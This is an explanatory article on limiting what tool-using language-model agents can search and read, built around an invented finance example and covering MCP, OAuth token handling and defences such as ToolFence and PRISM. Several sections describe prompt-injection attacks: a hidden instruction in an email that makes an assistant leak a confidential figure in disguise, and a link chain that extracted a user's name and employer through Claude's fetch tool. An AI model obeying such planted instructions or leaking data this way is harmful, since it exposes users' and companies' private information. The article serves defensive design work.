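# Security and authorisation limits on tool use by language model agents in retrieval systems

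## How a language model searches through tools

A language model generates text from patterns it learned from other text during training. That text does not include an organisation's newest documents, such as last week's contracts, and developers cannot easily add them to a finished model. Organisations therefore pair the model with a retrieval system, which finds relevant passages in a document collection and gives them to the model to use in its answer. In many current systems, the model starts the search itself by generating a structured request, known as a tool call. Software called the tool layer carries out the request and determines what the search can read, what it returns to the model, and what happens when part of it fails.

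### From fixed retrieval to search as a tool

Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) introduced the name retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, for a system that joined a search component to a text generator. They cut a 2018 copy of Wikipedia into 21 million chunks of 100 words each. One neural network turned every chunk z into a list of numbers d(z), and another turned the question x into a list q(x) of the same length. A chunk's relevance score was the inner product d(z) · q(x), calculated by multiplying the two lists position by position and adding up the results. The generator received the five or ten highest-scoring chunks, each joined to the question, and the system weighted the resulting answers by their chunks' scores. According to Minneker's university lecture *Retrieval-Augmented Generation and Tool Use* (2026), most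 production systems now skip the weighting and paste all the top chunks into a single prompt.

Retrieval substantially improved accuracy on Natural Questions, a standard set of factual questions. The system of Lewis and colleagues gave the exact answer 44.5% of the time, against 36.6% for the best model in their comparison that answered without retrieval, even though that model was many times larger. When none of the retrieved chunks contained the answer, the system still got 11.8% of the questions right, because the generator used what it had learned in training. This is useful for trivia but risky for questions about a company's accounts, since a model can produce a fluent answer whether or not the search found the documents.

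In this original design, the software always searches once, before the model writes anything. This is enough when one document contains the answer, but it works badly for a question such as how revenue changed between two quarters, which may take two searches and a subtraction. Minneker therefore treats retrieval as one of several tools that the model can call when needed, and discusses it alongside a pattern called ReAct, in which the model repeatedly writes a thought, takes an action such as a search, and observes the result. Taking more steps makes failure more likely. If each step succeeds 90% of the time and the steps fail independently, a chain of four succeeds only about 66% of the time (0.9⁴).

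### Priya's question

In an invented example, Priya, an engineering manager, asks her company's assistant what her contractors cost last quarter. She is allowed to read 2,000 of the 10,000 chunks in the company's collection. The answer is $400,000, the total of 40 invoices. The search index has four partitions, each holding ten of these invoices, together worth $100,000. When she asks, one partition times out. The collection also holds support tickets, which people outside the company can write, and one ticket contains text addressed to the assistant instead of the support staff.

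Her question sets off a loop with five steps:

1. The application sends the model her question along with a list of tool definitions. Each definition gives a tool's name, a description in ordinary language, and a schema, which is a formal statement of the arguments that the tool accepts.
2. The model generates a call, for example search("contractor invoices last quarter", "finance"), and stops.
3. The tool layer checks the call and then runs it or refuses it.
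4. The application adds the result to the conversation and sends everything back to the model.
5. The model generates another call, which returns the process to the third step, or it writes an answer.

In *Securing the Agent*, Arceo and Narsing (2026) write such a run as the sequence i₁, φ₁, r₁, i₂, φ₂, r₂, …, iₙ, ∅, rₙ. Each i is a round of text generation by the model, each φ is a tool call, and each r is a response. The ∅ in the final step means the model made no tool call, which ends the loop.

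### A call is a request

The model has no direct connection to the index. A tool call is text containing a tool's name and arguments, and it has no effect until a program acts on it. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a guide for developers building on its Claude models, states that the model "never runs anything on its own". Claude receives the tool's schema and the result, but not the code that runs the tool.

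The tool layer can refuse, narrow or add conditions to a call from Priya's assistant, and the model cannot bypass that decision as long as every route to the documents passes through the tool layer. The model also depends on the tool layer for all its information about the search. If the result contains 30 invoices and no mention of the partition that timed out, the model has no evidence that ten are missing and will probably report $300,000.

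Minneker gives a sample schema for a search tool that requires a non-empty query, limits the number of results to between 1 and 20, and rejects any argument that the schema does not list. When a call breaks these rules, the tool layer returns a structured error and the model gets up to two more attempts. This catches malformed calls but does not stop a well-formed call for another department's salaries, because a schema describes the form of a request and contains no information about who is making it.

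That information has to come from outside the model. OpenAI's *Function calling* guide advises developers not to make the model fill in arguments that the application already knows, such as an order number, which ordinary code can pass along. OpenAI gives this advice to reduce the model's work, but it also makes sense as a security measure. The system already knows Priya's identity from her login, and if it let the model write that identity into the call, the model could get it wrong.

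Security also depends on where the loop runs. If it runs in the client, the program on the user's side, a compromised client can skip the permission checks or call tools that it should not reach. Arceo and Narsing therefore argue for running the loop on the server. They concede that this adds delay for tools that could have run locally and gives developers less freedom to compose their own agents, and they consider the client a reasonable place for the loop where all the groups sharing a system trust one another. For some tools, the operator cannot choose where the loop runs. Anthropic runs web search on its own servers, where one request can trigger several searches before the application receives a response. That internal loop has a limit on its number of rounds, and a response that reaches the limit is marked as unfinished. An application that ignored the marker would present the results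 of an incomplete search as final.

### The parties and the protocol between them

Priya's search involves five parties. Priya is the user, and her employer is the operator, which configures the assistant, selects its tools and supplies their credentials. The model generates the tool calls, the tool layer checks and runs them, and the data source holds the documents.

Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975) defined a principal as the entity to which a computer system grants authorisations, and hence the unit of accountability. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, arranges the principals of an agent system in layers: the human user at the top, then the operator, the main agent, any helper agents it starts, and the tools and data sources at the bottom. In a well-built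 system, authority can only shrink as it passes down these layers. Neither the user nor the operator can authorise a request alone, because an operator may offer a tool that a particular user has no right to use, and a user may ask for something that the operator's policy forbids.

Anthropic also uses the word "principal" for itself, the operators who build on its models, and the end users, the parties that Claude has to weigh when it decides how to be helpful. The outsider who wrote the support ticket is not a principal in either sense, yet the ticket's text can reach the model through the same channel as the invoices. Surapani and colleagues point out that data sources need protection from unauthorised reading but also supply content that nobody has vouched for.

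The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard for connecting models to tools, which Anthropic introduced in 2024 (Granados, 2026, *MCP 2026 changes the rules*). Without a common standard, developers had to build each connection between an application and a data source separately. MCP is now widely used. In July 2026 its maintainers reported close to half a billion downloads a month of its main software kits (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Surapani and colleagues cite a count of 177,436 tools that developers published in public MCP repositories between November 2024 and February 2026.

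The Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) divides the work among three kinds of program: hosts, clients and servers. The host, which is the application Priya uses, keeps the full conversation, enforces security policy and handles her authorisation decisions. It creates clients, each of which talks to exactly one server. A server offers tools, such as a search of the finance documents, and receives only the information it needs. The tool layer described above consists of the servers and the parts of the host that pass calls to them.

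The Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) specifies that a client sends "tools/list" to learn which tools a server offers and "tools/call" to use one. The server may shorten the list to fit the caller's permissions, so it can leave out a payroll tool when Priya's assistant asks. Servers must validate inputs, control access, limit the rate of calls and sanitise outputs. The protocol recommends, but does not require, that a person always be able to deny a call. When a tool fails, the server sets an error flag in the result so that the model can correct the call and try again. The flag is either true or false, so the tool's developer must decide how to report a partial failure, such as a search that reached only three of four partitions.

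MCP standardises the form of a request and assigns responsibility for checking it. Servers must have "proper access controls", but the operator has to decide what is proper for its own documents, including which 2,000 chunks Priya may read.

### Older principles

The rules for making that decision are much older than language models. Saltzer and Schroeder listed eight design principles for protecting information on shared computers, and three of them apply directly to tool calls.

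Least privilege means that every program and user should work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". Its main purpose is to limit the damage from an accident or error. Answering Priya's question requires permission to read some invoices, but not to edit them or to read the other 8,000 chunks.

Complete mediation means that the system checks every access to every object, every time. Saltzer and Schroeder were wary of designs that save time by remembering the result of an earlier check, because someone's authority may have changed since. The current version of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) lets clients keep a copy of the tool list for a period that the server sets, which is five minutes in one of the specification's examples. If Priya loses her access to the finance tool in the third minute, her assistant may still list it, so the server has to check her authority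 when the call arrives. Servers can also issue handles, which are identifiers that let a later call refer to earlier work, and the specification similarly advises servers to check the caller's authority each time a handle comes back.

Fail-safe defaults mean that the system refuses access unless a rule grants it. Saltzer and Schroeder argued that a mistake in a rule granting access tends to shut out someone who should have got in, and that person complains, whereas a mistake in a list of exclusions tends to admit someone who should have been kept out, and nobody notices. Their argument holds less strongly for search, where users may not know that anything was refused. When a search wrongly leaves out five of Priya's invoices, she sees only a shorter list and a smaller total. The default is still right, but somebody has to make the refusals visible, or these errors will go unnoticed too.

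Saltzer and Schroeder thought that their principles "serve best as warnings" rather than as absolute rules, and that a design that breaks one deserves a careful second look.

A program that has more authority than its user can end up doing things the user is not allowed to do. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes a case from the 1970s at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. The operators had given a compiler (a program that translates source code) permission to write to its own directory so that it could record usage statistics there. The same directory held the company's billing records. Users could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output, and one user named the billing file. The user had no permission to write to that file, but the operating system checked the compiler's permission instead and allowed the write, and the billing information was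 lost.

Hardy traced the problem to the compiler having two sources of authority, the user and its own installation, with no way to specify which one applied to a given file. Tymshare first added a system call that let a program switch between its two authorities, but some applications soon needed more than two. Hardy came to favour capabilities, which are references that both identify a file and carry the permission to use it. The user would then give the compiler a capability for the output file, and a user with no right to the billing file could not supply one for it.

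A search service that can read all 10,000 chunks and takes requests on Priya's behalf is in the same position as the compiler. The Model Context Protocol's *Security best practices* uses Hardy's term, "confused deputy", for a related fault, in which a server passes a user's access token to another service unchanged. At Tymshare, a person typed the name of the billing file, but in an agent, a model writes the arguments of a tool call after reading text that may include an outsider's support ticket.

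### Four limits

Applied to a search like Priya's, these ideas lead to four limits on the tool layer. Two are mainly about security:

- A search must not read anything that the user behind it is not allowed to read.
- Text that a search retrieves must not act as an instruction.

The other two are mainly about reliability:

- A search that failed in part must come back with a clear statement that it did.
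- When tools are unavailable, the system must still be able to respond, even if all it can do is tell the user that it cannot answer.

The categories overlap. Saltzer and Schroeder counted denial of use as a security violation alongside unauthorised reading and unauthorised changes, and an attacker who can make one partition time out can lower Priya's total by $100,000 without reading any invoices. The limits can also conflict. If the service that checks permissions goes down, fail-safe defaults require the search to fail closed, which means refusing access when the check cannot finish. That protects the 8,000 chunks Priya is not allowed to read, but it also withholds the 2,000 she is. Unless the tool layer reports the reason, the empty result looks the same as one for a quarter without contractors.

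## Whose permissions a search uses

The identity that the tool layer presents to the document collection determines whether a search stays within what its user is allowed to read. When Priya asks what her contractors cost, the search can run with her permissions or with the search program's, which may cover all 10,000 chunks.

### Searching with the program's authority

The easiest way to connect a search tool to a collection is through a service account, an identity that belongs to a program rather than a person. The operator sets up one credential for every employee's searches. Since the tool has to find documents for anyone who asks, the operator gives the account permission to read everything.

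Priya's question then passes every check. The model generates a search call, and the tool layer sends the query to the index with the service account's credential. The index checks that the service account may read each matching chunk, ranks the chunks by relevance, and returns the best ones. These chunks may include other departments' invoices or a confidential plan to end some of the contracts. Instructing the model to withhold such passages is weak protection, because the text is already in the model's context and the model has no reliable record of what Priya may read.

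This is another example of the confused deputy problem, and it can occur without an attacker. Bhatt, Rajore and colleagues (2025), in the Microsoft paper *Position*, warn that such leaks can happen in routine use. They cite a 2024 news report that customers of Microsoft's Copilot assistant had found it could let them read HR documents and chief executives' emails.

A service account also makes leaks harder to investigate, because the index's log records the account and not the employee. Surapani and colleagues argue that every consequential action by an agent should be traceable to a person, stay within what that person delegated, and be open to challenge afterwards. They found few documented deployments that reliably meet all three conditions.

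### The intersection rule

A short formula gives the scope that a search should have:

allowed scope = user ∩ agent ∩ task

The symbol ∩ means that only items belonging to every set remain. The user set holds what the person may access, the agent set holds what the operator has opened to this assistant, and the task set holds what the current request needs. With invented figures, and one chunk per invoice, Priya's search looks like this:

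| Set | Contents | Chunks |
|---|---|---|
| User | Everything Priya may read | 2,000 |
| Agent | The company's finance and project files | 6,000 |
| Task | All contractor invoices from last quarter | 260 |
| Intersection | Priya's contractor invoices from last quarter | 40 |

Under a service account, the user's permissions no longer limit the search, so it can reach all 260 invoices. If the other 220 are similar in size to hers, the assistant could report a total of $2.6 million instead of $400,000, which would be wrong and would also leak information about invoices she isn't allowed to see.

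The agent and task sets protect Priya's own documents. She may read her team's performance reviews, but the operator has no reason to open them to an assistant that answers questions about costs. The intersection also limits operations. If Priya may edit invoices and the assistant may only read them, the intersection allows only reading. The task set is the hardest to define, because it has to come from a request in ordinary language.

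An agent may also pass work to other agents. Suppose Priya's assistant asks a helper agent to add up the invoices. If Sₖ is the scope at one step of the chain and Rₖ is the set that the next agent may use for its part of the work, the next scope should be

Sₖ₊₁ = Sₖ ∩ Rₖ

An intersection contains nothing outside the sets that form it, so however long the chain becomes, the last agent cannot reach anything outside Priya's original scope. This guarantee holds only if every hop narrows the scope or leaves it unchanged. If the helper queries the finance database with its own service account, the database checks only that account, and the narrowing at earlier steps has no effect.

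Surapani and colleagues expect authority to shrink this way in a well-built system, and they note that real delegation can also branch and merge. Branching causes no difficulty, since each branch stays inside the original scope. Merging is riskier, because a helper that works for Priya and a colleague at the same time must keep their permissions separate. The rule also applies to only one call at a time, so many permitted calls can add up to more than anyone intended to allow. Surapani and colleagues list limits on this kind of aggregation among the main unsolved problems.

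### How Priya's authority reaches the documents

To apply the rule, the data source needs trustworthy evidence that a request comes from Priya. For this, MCP uses OAuth, a family of standards that lets a person give an application limited access to an account without handing over a password. The evidence is an access token, a string of characters that the application attaches to its requests. Each token carries scopes, which are named permissions such as "files:read". A program called the authorisation server logs people in and issues the tokens. In a company, this is usually the login system that staff already use.

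The Model Context Protocol sets out the process, which for Priya's assistant has five steps:

1. The assistant's MCP client calls the finance server without a token. The server refuses with status code 401, and its reply shows where to find the authorisation server and which scopes the client should request.
2. The client opens the authorisation server's page in Priya's browser. Its request names the scopes and the server on which it will use them.
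3. Priya logs in and approves the request, and the authorisation server sends a temporary code back through her browser.
4. The client exchanges the code for an access token. It also has to present a secret that it created earlier, so that someone who intercepts the code cannot use it alone.
5. The client attaches the token to every request, and the finance server validates it each time.

After validating the token, the finance server still has to look up Priya's permissions and restrict the search to the 40 invoices she may see. It can take her identity from the token. A scope such as "invoices:read" shows that the assistant may read invoices for her, but not which ones. The Model Context Protocol's security guidance describes relying on a token's scopes without further server checks as a common mistake.

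Anyone who holds a token can normally use it, and Priya's assistant may also connect to servers that other companies run. If a dishonest travel-booking server received a token that the finance server would accept, it could read her invoices. Audience binding prevents this by tying each token to one server. The client tells the authorisation server which server it wants to reach, using the "resource" parameter that Campbell, Bradley and Tschofenig define in *RFC 8707*. The authorisation server writes that server's name into the token, and the finance server rejects any token that names a different server.

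This protection can fail in practice. MCP clients must send the parameter even to authorisation servers that do not support it, and those may issue tokens without the binding. The server's own check may also be missing, because the built-in check in the official Python software kit stays off unless the developer switches it on, according to the kit's guide, Model Context Protocol's *Authorization*. Leaving it unset produces a warning, and version 3.0 will turn it on by default. It is currently off by default because some login systems label tokens with their own identifiers instead of the server's address, and developers who use those systems have to write the comparison themselves.

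### From one service to the next

The finance server may hold no documents and instead query a separate document store. MCP forbids the server from forwarding Priya's token to that store, a practice known as token passthrough.

The store would have to accept a token meant for another server, which defeats audience binding. If several services accept the same token, an attacker who compromises one can use the token to access the others. According to the Model Context Protocol, clients could also use such a token directly with the store, bypassing the finance server's rate limits and request checks, and the store's logs could attribute requests to the wrong party.

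One advantage of forwarding the token is that it identifies the request to the store as Priya's. Without forwarding, the finance server needs a second token, and the ban on passthrough does not specify whose authority that token should carry. A server can comply with the ban and still query the store through a service account that can read everything, in which case the search can again return documents Priya is not allowed to read.

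Token exchange is a better solution. *RFC 8693*, an IETF standard by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, specifies how a program can use one security token to request another. The finance server presents Priya's token to the authorisation server to get a new one that works only at the document store. The standard covers impersonation, in which the store cannot distinguish the finance server from Priya, and delegation, in which the token identifies Priya as the person whose authority is in use and the finance server as the party acting for her. The "act" field identifies the acting party, and the "may_act" field identifies a party with permission to act.

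Delegation suits an agent system better because the store can apply Priya's permissions and still log which program made the request. It also lets the authorisation server enforce the intersection rule by issuing a new token that is no broader than the old one. The operator must set that policy and choose to use token exchange, which the core MCP specification does not require. Longer chains are harder to record. McGuinness (2026), in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, notes that existing standards have no consistent way to represent delegated actors across different kinds of token. That proposal was an individual draft due to expire on 1 November 2026.

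### Asking for more

Priya's first token might cover only invoices. If she then asks how the costs compare with the signed contracts, the finance server rejects the call with status code 403 and lists the scopes the call needs. The client sends her back to the authorisation server, where she can approve or decline, and retries the call if she approves. MCP's term for this is step-up authorisation. The protocol recommends that servers list every missing scope at once, so that one question does not cause several prompts, and that clients stop retrying after a few failed attempts.

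When the client requests new scopes, it includes all those it requested before. Otherwise Priya could lose access to invoices when she gains access to contracts. The drawback is that permissions accumulate. By the end of an afternoon, her token may cover invoices, contracts and budgets, although her current question needs only one of them. The finance server can still limit each search to documents Priya may read, but the token's scopes no longer closely match the task.

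The Model Context Protocol recommends a small initial set of scopes, because a broad token does more damage if it leaks and users tend to decline requests with long lists of permissions. It also recommends that servers bundle scopes that people commonly use together, to reduce the number of prompts. Bundling gives each token more access, so the operator has to balance the two recommendations. If the server's first refusal lists no scopes, the client by default requests every scope that the server has published. A server that publishes its full list will receive requests for far more access than a search needs.

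In a company, consent from each employee may not be the right control. Enterprise-Managed Authorization, an optional extension to the Model Context Protocol (MCP), lets the company's login system decide which servers its staff can use. According to the MCP proposal for the extension, users no longer have to connect each service by hand, and administrators gain visibility and control. Employees then see fewer prompts, so the administrators' policy has to set the limits that employees might have set by refusing access.

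### The revision of July 2026

Most of this machinery is older than the current revision of MCP, dated 28 July 2026. Tabata (2026), in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28*, counts six refinements to authorisation and finds no fundamentally new concepts among them. A comparison with the Model Context Protocol's previous revision, of November 2025, supports that reading:

| Part of the design | November 2025 | July 2026 |
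|---|---|---|
| Using authorisation at all | Optional | Optional |
| Server checks that a token names it as the audience | Required with authorisation | Unchanged |
| Ban on token passthrough | Required with authorisation | Unchanged |
| Client checks which authorisation server replied | No such rule | Required when the reply names the server |
| Keeping earlier scopes when asking for more | Recommended for servers | Recommended for clients |

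If a client uses several authorisation servers, a dishonest one could trick it into sending over a code that an honest server issued. Under the July revision, the client records which server it expects to hear from and compares that with the name in the reply. This new check works only if the honest server includes its name, which the revision recommends but does not yet require.

According to the Model Context Protocol (2026), the revision also ties a client's credentials to the authorisation server that issued them and starts to phase out an older way for clients to register themselves automatically. The same announcement reports that developers spend most of their integration time on authorisation. This helps to explain the appeal of a single service account.

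The first row of the table matters most for Priya because a finance server with no authorisation still conforms to MCP. The specification recommends its OAuth process for servers that clients reach over HTTP. Servers that run on the user's machine and exchange text directly with the client should instead take their credentials from the environment. The Python guide warns that none of its token checks apply to these local servers. A local server has whatever access its environment gives it, so the operator has to apply the intersection rule when choosing those credentials.

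### When an answer has several readers

The intersection rule assumes that the person who asks is the only person who reads the answer. That assumption fails in an example from Bhatt and colleagues, in which Alice asks an email assistant to draft a reply to Bob. Bob has no access to her files, but his message contains a hidden instruction to look up a confidential figure and include it in the reply in disguised form. The assistant finds the figure in Alice's documents and writes a reply that looks harmless. Alice reads the draft, notices nothing, and sends it to Bob.

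Alice had the right to read everything that the search retrieved, so a check of her permissions would have found no fault. The trouble is that Bob reads the output. Bhatt and colleagues therefore propose that a document may enter the model's context only if every participant may read it. With the person who asks counted as one of the readers, the formula becomes:

allowed scope = (reader₁ ∩ reader₂ ∩ … ∩ readerₙ) ∩ agent ∩ task

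Everyone with permission to open a shared document counts as a reader. The same principle applies to fine-tuning, in which a company trains a model further on its own documents. Only people who may read all the training documents should use the resulting model. If no fine-tuned model is open to every participant, for example because one of them works for another company, the system has to use a general public model instead.

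Bhatt and colleagues prefer this check to filters because filters are probabilistic. A filter on incoming text has to recognise a hidden instruction, although Alice's manager might legitimately ask for the same figure. A filter on outgoing text has to recognise a disguised secret, usually without knowing what the recipient may read. If attempts were independent, a filter that stops 99% of them would still have about a 63% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) of letting through at least one of 100. They also argue that CaMeL, a design that prevents retrieved text from changing the sequence of steps, would not stop this attack. A permission check avoids judging the text by comparing Bob's name with the document's access list. If he is not on the list, the figure never reaches the model and cannot leak through the reply.

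The argument is convincing for documents whose access lists are correct, but Bhatt and colleagues acknowledge that lists can contain errors and change over time. The check also covers only readers identified in advance. If Priya asks for a summary for herself and forwards it a week later, the system will have checked only her permissions.

The larger drawback is that searches become less useful, because each additional reader can only shrink the set of allowed documents. Suppose Priya wants to answer Tom, a contractor who asks when the company will pay him. Tom may read his own three invoices but not the payment schedule, so the rule excludes the one document that contains the answer. People regularly pass on facts from documents that the recipient is not allowed to open, and an access list does not record which facts they may share.

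Bhatt and colleagues' solution is to ask the user for consent. If Alice reviews drafts before they are sent, the assistant can ask her permission to use a document that Bob is not allowed to read. If it sends messages without review, it must leave the document out. Asking about the document is more informative than showing her the draft, because a request to use a revenue report in a reply about a meeting looks odd even when the draft does not. But the outcome depends on Alice's attention, and the strict guarantee no longer holds for anything she approves. If most replies to outsiders prompt such a request, she may start approving the requests without reading them.

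The paper does not measure how many useful documents the rule would exclude from ordinary searches. Microsoft has put the fine-tuning part of the framework into a product, Copilot Tuning, but the retrieval rule remains a proposal. A company could reasonably apply the rule first to messages to outsiders, where a leak is hardest to reverse, and accept broader sharing among colleagues who already have similar access.

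### Agents with no user present

Some agents run without a user. Priya's company, for example, might have one that totals contractor costs every night. The formula seems to fail for such an agent because the set of user permissions is empty, so the intersection is also empty and the agent can read nothing. Developers can fairly object that the agent needs its own identity.

Model Context Protocol's *OAuth Client Credentials* describes an optional MCP extension that lets an agent prove its own identity to the authorisation server and receive a token without a browser or a login. The agent can use a short-lived signed statement, which the guide recommends, or a stored secret. If the secret leaks, an attacker can pose as the agent until the operator replaces it. The guide reserves the extension for work without a user and directs developers to the standard process when a person should authorise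 the access.

An agent with its own identity is still not entitled to read everything. The operator takes the user's place in the formula and grants the nightly job the read access to contractor invoices that it needs. Giving each job a separate account limits what each account can access, and naming an owner makes the job's actions traceable to a person. The readers' permissions also matter. If the nightly report goes to five managers, Bhatt and colleagues' rule would limit it to invoices that all five may read, or the operator could produce a separate report for each manager.

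Many background tasks have a user who has gone home. If Priya starts a long analysis at five o'clock, the agent can continue under her authority with a refresh token, which obtains new access tokens without another login. Tabata notes that the July revision clarifies how clients request refresh tokens, with long-running agents in mind. The search stays within Priya's permissions, and if she loses access to the finance files overnight, a server that checks her current permissions will stop the analysis. For a monthly payroll report that has to keep running when staff change, it is better for the agent to have its own account.

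Background agents also have nobody to ask for more access. The Model Context Protocol allows a client acting on its own behalf either to attempt step-up authorisation or to abort the request at once. If a job lacks the access it needs, it is safer to let it stop and notify its owner than to grant extra permissions in advance. The owner can then decide whether the job needs the additional documents.

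## Limiting tools and arguments to the task

Priya's permissions cover 2,000 chunks, but her question about contractor costs needs only 40 of them. A badly chosen query, or an instruction hidden in a support ticket, could bring any of the other 1,960 into the model's context without breaking a permission rule. To prevent this, the tool layer has to work out which chunks the task needs, which is the task set in the intersection rule, and limit each search to them.

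### Four places to narrow a search

Surapani and colleagues distinguish several levels at which least privilege applies to an agent. Apart from delegation to helper agents, there are four:

| Level | What the tool layer limits | Priya's search |
|---|---|---|
| Visible tools | Which tools the model can call at all | Invoice search, but no email tool |
| Current step | Whether this step needs the tool | Contract search opens only if she asks about contracts |
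| Arguments | Which values a call may contain | Finance documents from last quarter |
| Returned data | How much of the result reaches the model | Amounts and dates, without bank details |

In *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive*, Iyer and Babu (2026) tested limits on which tools an agent can see. Their simulated assistant had 100 tools, 26 of which could change, send or delete something. They scripted it to obey any planted instruction that named a visible tool. With all the tools visible, every attack succeeded. Showing only the ten tools that best matched the request did not help, since a tool for sending email closely matches a request to summarise an email. Iyer and Babu's own method reveals a risky tool only when the task needs it and a trusted step, such as user confirmation, has authorised it. No attack succeeded against this method, and the result held when seven hosted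 language models replaced the script.

The method plans a route to the goal and adds a penalty for risky tools, so its success depends on how that penalty is set. When the penalty was too low, the method kept planning short routes through tools that it then withheld, and half of the tasks that needed authorisation failed. None of them failed with a higher penalty. Iyer and Babu acknowledge that the method does not check the arguments of an authorised tool, and that it fails if retrieved text can set an authorisation.

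Checks on arguments matter most in retrieval systems, where search may be the agent's only tool. The operator cannot remove search from the agent without ending the service, so the limits have to apply to the tool's arguments and results. Developers often have to add these limits themselves. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026), an audit of common agent frameworks, found that the frameworks let developers choose an agent's tools but do not authorise each call by default.

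### How the scope widens by accident

Convenience features in a search tool can bypass these limits even without an attack. Companies often keep the documents of several departments or customers in one search service and use an argument such as "tenant" or "index" to select among them. As with Priya's identity, the tool layer should set this value and leave it out of the schema, so that the model cannot select the wrong one. Where the model needs to choose, for example between invoices and contracts, the schema can limit it to a fixed list.

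Wildcards cause a similar problem. A source value of "*" usually means every source, and a developer may make it the default when a call omits the argument. Forgetting the argument then widens the search to every source, including any the company connects later. Treating a missing source as an error is safer.

Retries can widen a search in ways that are harder to notice. Suppose the model misspells a supplier's name and the search finds nothing. The tool may try again with fewer filters. If it drops the date filter, it could return four quarters of Priya's invoices, and the assistant might report $1.6 million instead of $400,000. If the retry clears a filter list that includes the permission filter, the search covers all 10,000 chunks. The tool layer should keep permission filters where the retry code cannot change them, and report any other filter it relaxes.

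A tool that only reads can also send data out. When a tool fetches a web page, the site's owner receives the requested address, which can contain information. Willison (2026) describes how Anthropic guarded against this in its Claude chat assistant. The fetch tool could open only exact addresses that the user had typed or that the companion search tool had returned, so an attacker could not get the model to add private facts to an address and visit it. But the rule had an exception for links on pages the tool had already fetched, and an attacker could write those links. Ayush Paul used the exception to build a site on which the sequence of links that Claude followed revealed the user's name, home city and employer. Anthropic has since removed the exception.

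### ToolFence: compiling a request into limits

*ToolFence* (Li, Cao and Xiao, 2026) presents a system that derives limits from the user's request before the agent reads any outside text, then checks every argument against those limits. In the main example, a user asks an agent to pay a bill, and an attacker sends a message proposing the same payment to a different account. A list of allowed tools would let the attacker's payment through because the tool and the amount are both correct.

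Applied to Priya's question, ToolFence would work in four steps:

1. A separate language model reads her request and the operator's tool definitions, and writes a list of permissions. It sees no documents or tool results, so the support ticket cannot influence it.
2. Each permission specifies a tool, the kind of effect it has, how often the agent may use it, and a rule for each argument. A rule can fix the argument to a value from the request or a trusted record, require a value from the output of a particular earlier call, or leave the model free to choose. Here, the source and the quarter would be fixed and the search wording free. If the assistant then looked up a contract, the supplier number would have to come from one of the invoices it had found.
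3. Ordinary code compares every proposed call with the permissions, without using a model.
4. If a call needs a permission that the list lacks, another isolated model decides whether Priya's request justifies adding it. The agent then has to propose the call again, and the code checks it as before.

In the third step, a call has to pass every part of this test, where ∧ means "and":

allowed = tool and effect match ∧ stage fits ∧ arguments fit ∧ uses left > 0

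The stage is the point the task has reached, so permission to pay a bill after reading it does not allow the agent to pay it beforehand. Retrieved text can supply a value that a rule requires, but it cannot create a permission. CapScope, a design for coding agents in *Authority Is Not a String* (2026), similarly sets an upper limit on permissions for the whole task before repository text or tool output is available.

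Li and colleagues tested ToolFence on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, travel, banking and messaging tasks with hostile instructions planted in them. With Qwen3-max, ToolFence reduced the attack success rate from 21.2% to 0%. The share of ordinary tasks completed fell from 66.3% to 64.3%. On a sample of 200 cases, ToolFence increased the average time from 6.3 to 10.3 seconds, while the stricter CaMeL design took 81.7 seconds.

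ToolFence was much less effective on AgentLAB, where attackers spread their instructions across several records. It reduced attack success from 76.3% to 29.4%. Together, the records can make a malicious step look necessary to the task, so the reviewing model may approve it.

Li and colleagues also tested the effect of removing parts of the system. On a third benchmark, with Llama 3.3 70B, removing the argument checks raised attack success from 5.1% to 24.0%. Removing the reviewing model barely changed attack success, but it lowered task completion under attack from 44.3% to 35.8%, below the 40.1% of an agent with no defence. The initial list evidently leaves out many steps that tasks turn out to need, so a system that never revises it blocks too much legitimate work.

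In a separate test of false denials, ToolFence refused none of 227 legitimate calls and let through five of 285 unauthorised ones. Checking only the tool's name let through 254. These figures are limited evidence of general performance, because the stage and usage checks accounted for 226 of the 280 refusals and the researchers had added violations of exactly those two kinds to the test set. They had also added matching legitimate calls, so the absence of false denials may not carry over to everyday requests. All five failures came from one task, in which the user's own request gave the attacker's account number as a new landlord's, and argument checks cannot catch a deception that happens before the request.

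ToolFence also treats reading as low-risk. Reads have no usage limit, and the reviewing model is instructed to grant them unless they plainly serve a different goal. This makes sense when the main danger is a fraudulent payment, but in a retrieval system an unnecessary read may itself be the harm. An operator could mark the source and the period as sensitive arguments. But the published tests concentrate on unauthorised actions, so they reveal little about how often ToolFence would stop an excessive search.

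### PRISM, Progent and MiniScope

Luo, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM*, choose an agent's tools by experiment. They run tasks in an isolated test environment, take tools away, and observe whether the agent still succeeds. A tool's necessity is the difference between two probabilities:

necessity = P(success with the tool) − P(success without it)

In one example, an assistant read deployment logs and filed bug reports. It used a command-line tool in 31% of its runs, but removing that tool made no noticeable difference, because the assistant could read copies of the logs elsewhere. Removing its file-reading tool cut the success rate from 93% to 5%. An operator who kept the most frequently used tools would have kept the command-line tool, even though it was dangerous and the assistant did not need it.

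From such experiments, PRISM learns to predict which sets of tools are sufficient and groups similar tasks into roles, about seven per benchmark. When a new task arrives, it assigns a role from the task's description. Luo and colleagues compared it with other designs on 325 tasks:

| Method | Tasks completed | Tools available | High-risk tools within reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full access | 79.4% | 45.7 | 100% |
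| CaMeL | 77.1% | 15.3 | 36.5% |
| Progent | 76.3% | 14.0 | 33.8% |
| PRISM | 78.2% | 9.9 | 15.9% |

The last column estimates how far an attacker could get after taking control of one tool, given that its output can feed other tools. Simulated attacks showed the same pattern. In 486 AgentDojo cases, agents carried out at least one high-risk action 58.2% of the time with full access, 20.5% with Progent and 6.1% with PRISM. Luo and colleagues wrote the Progent rules themselves, so the comparison partly measures the quality of those rules. They also used four models from 2024, and newer agents may be better at finding ways around a missing tool.

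The 15.9% figure has a more serious limitation for Priya's employer, because on two of the three benchmarks Luo and colleagues counted only tools that write, send or execute something as high-risk. On those benchmarks, a search tool that could read every document in the company would not have raised the score. PRISM also grants access to whole tools, so it could give the assistant invoice search but could not limit that search to 40 invoices. It works best alongside a system that checks tool arguments.

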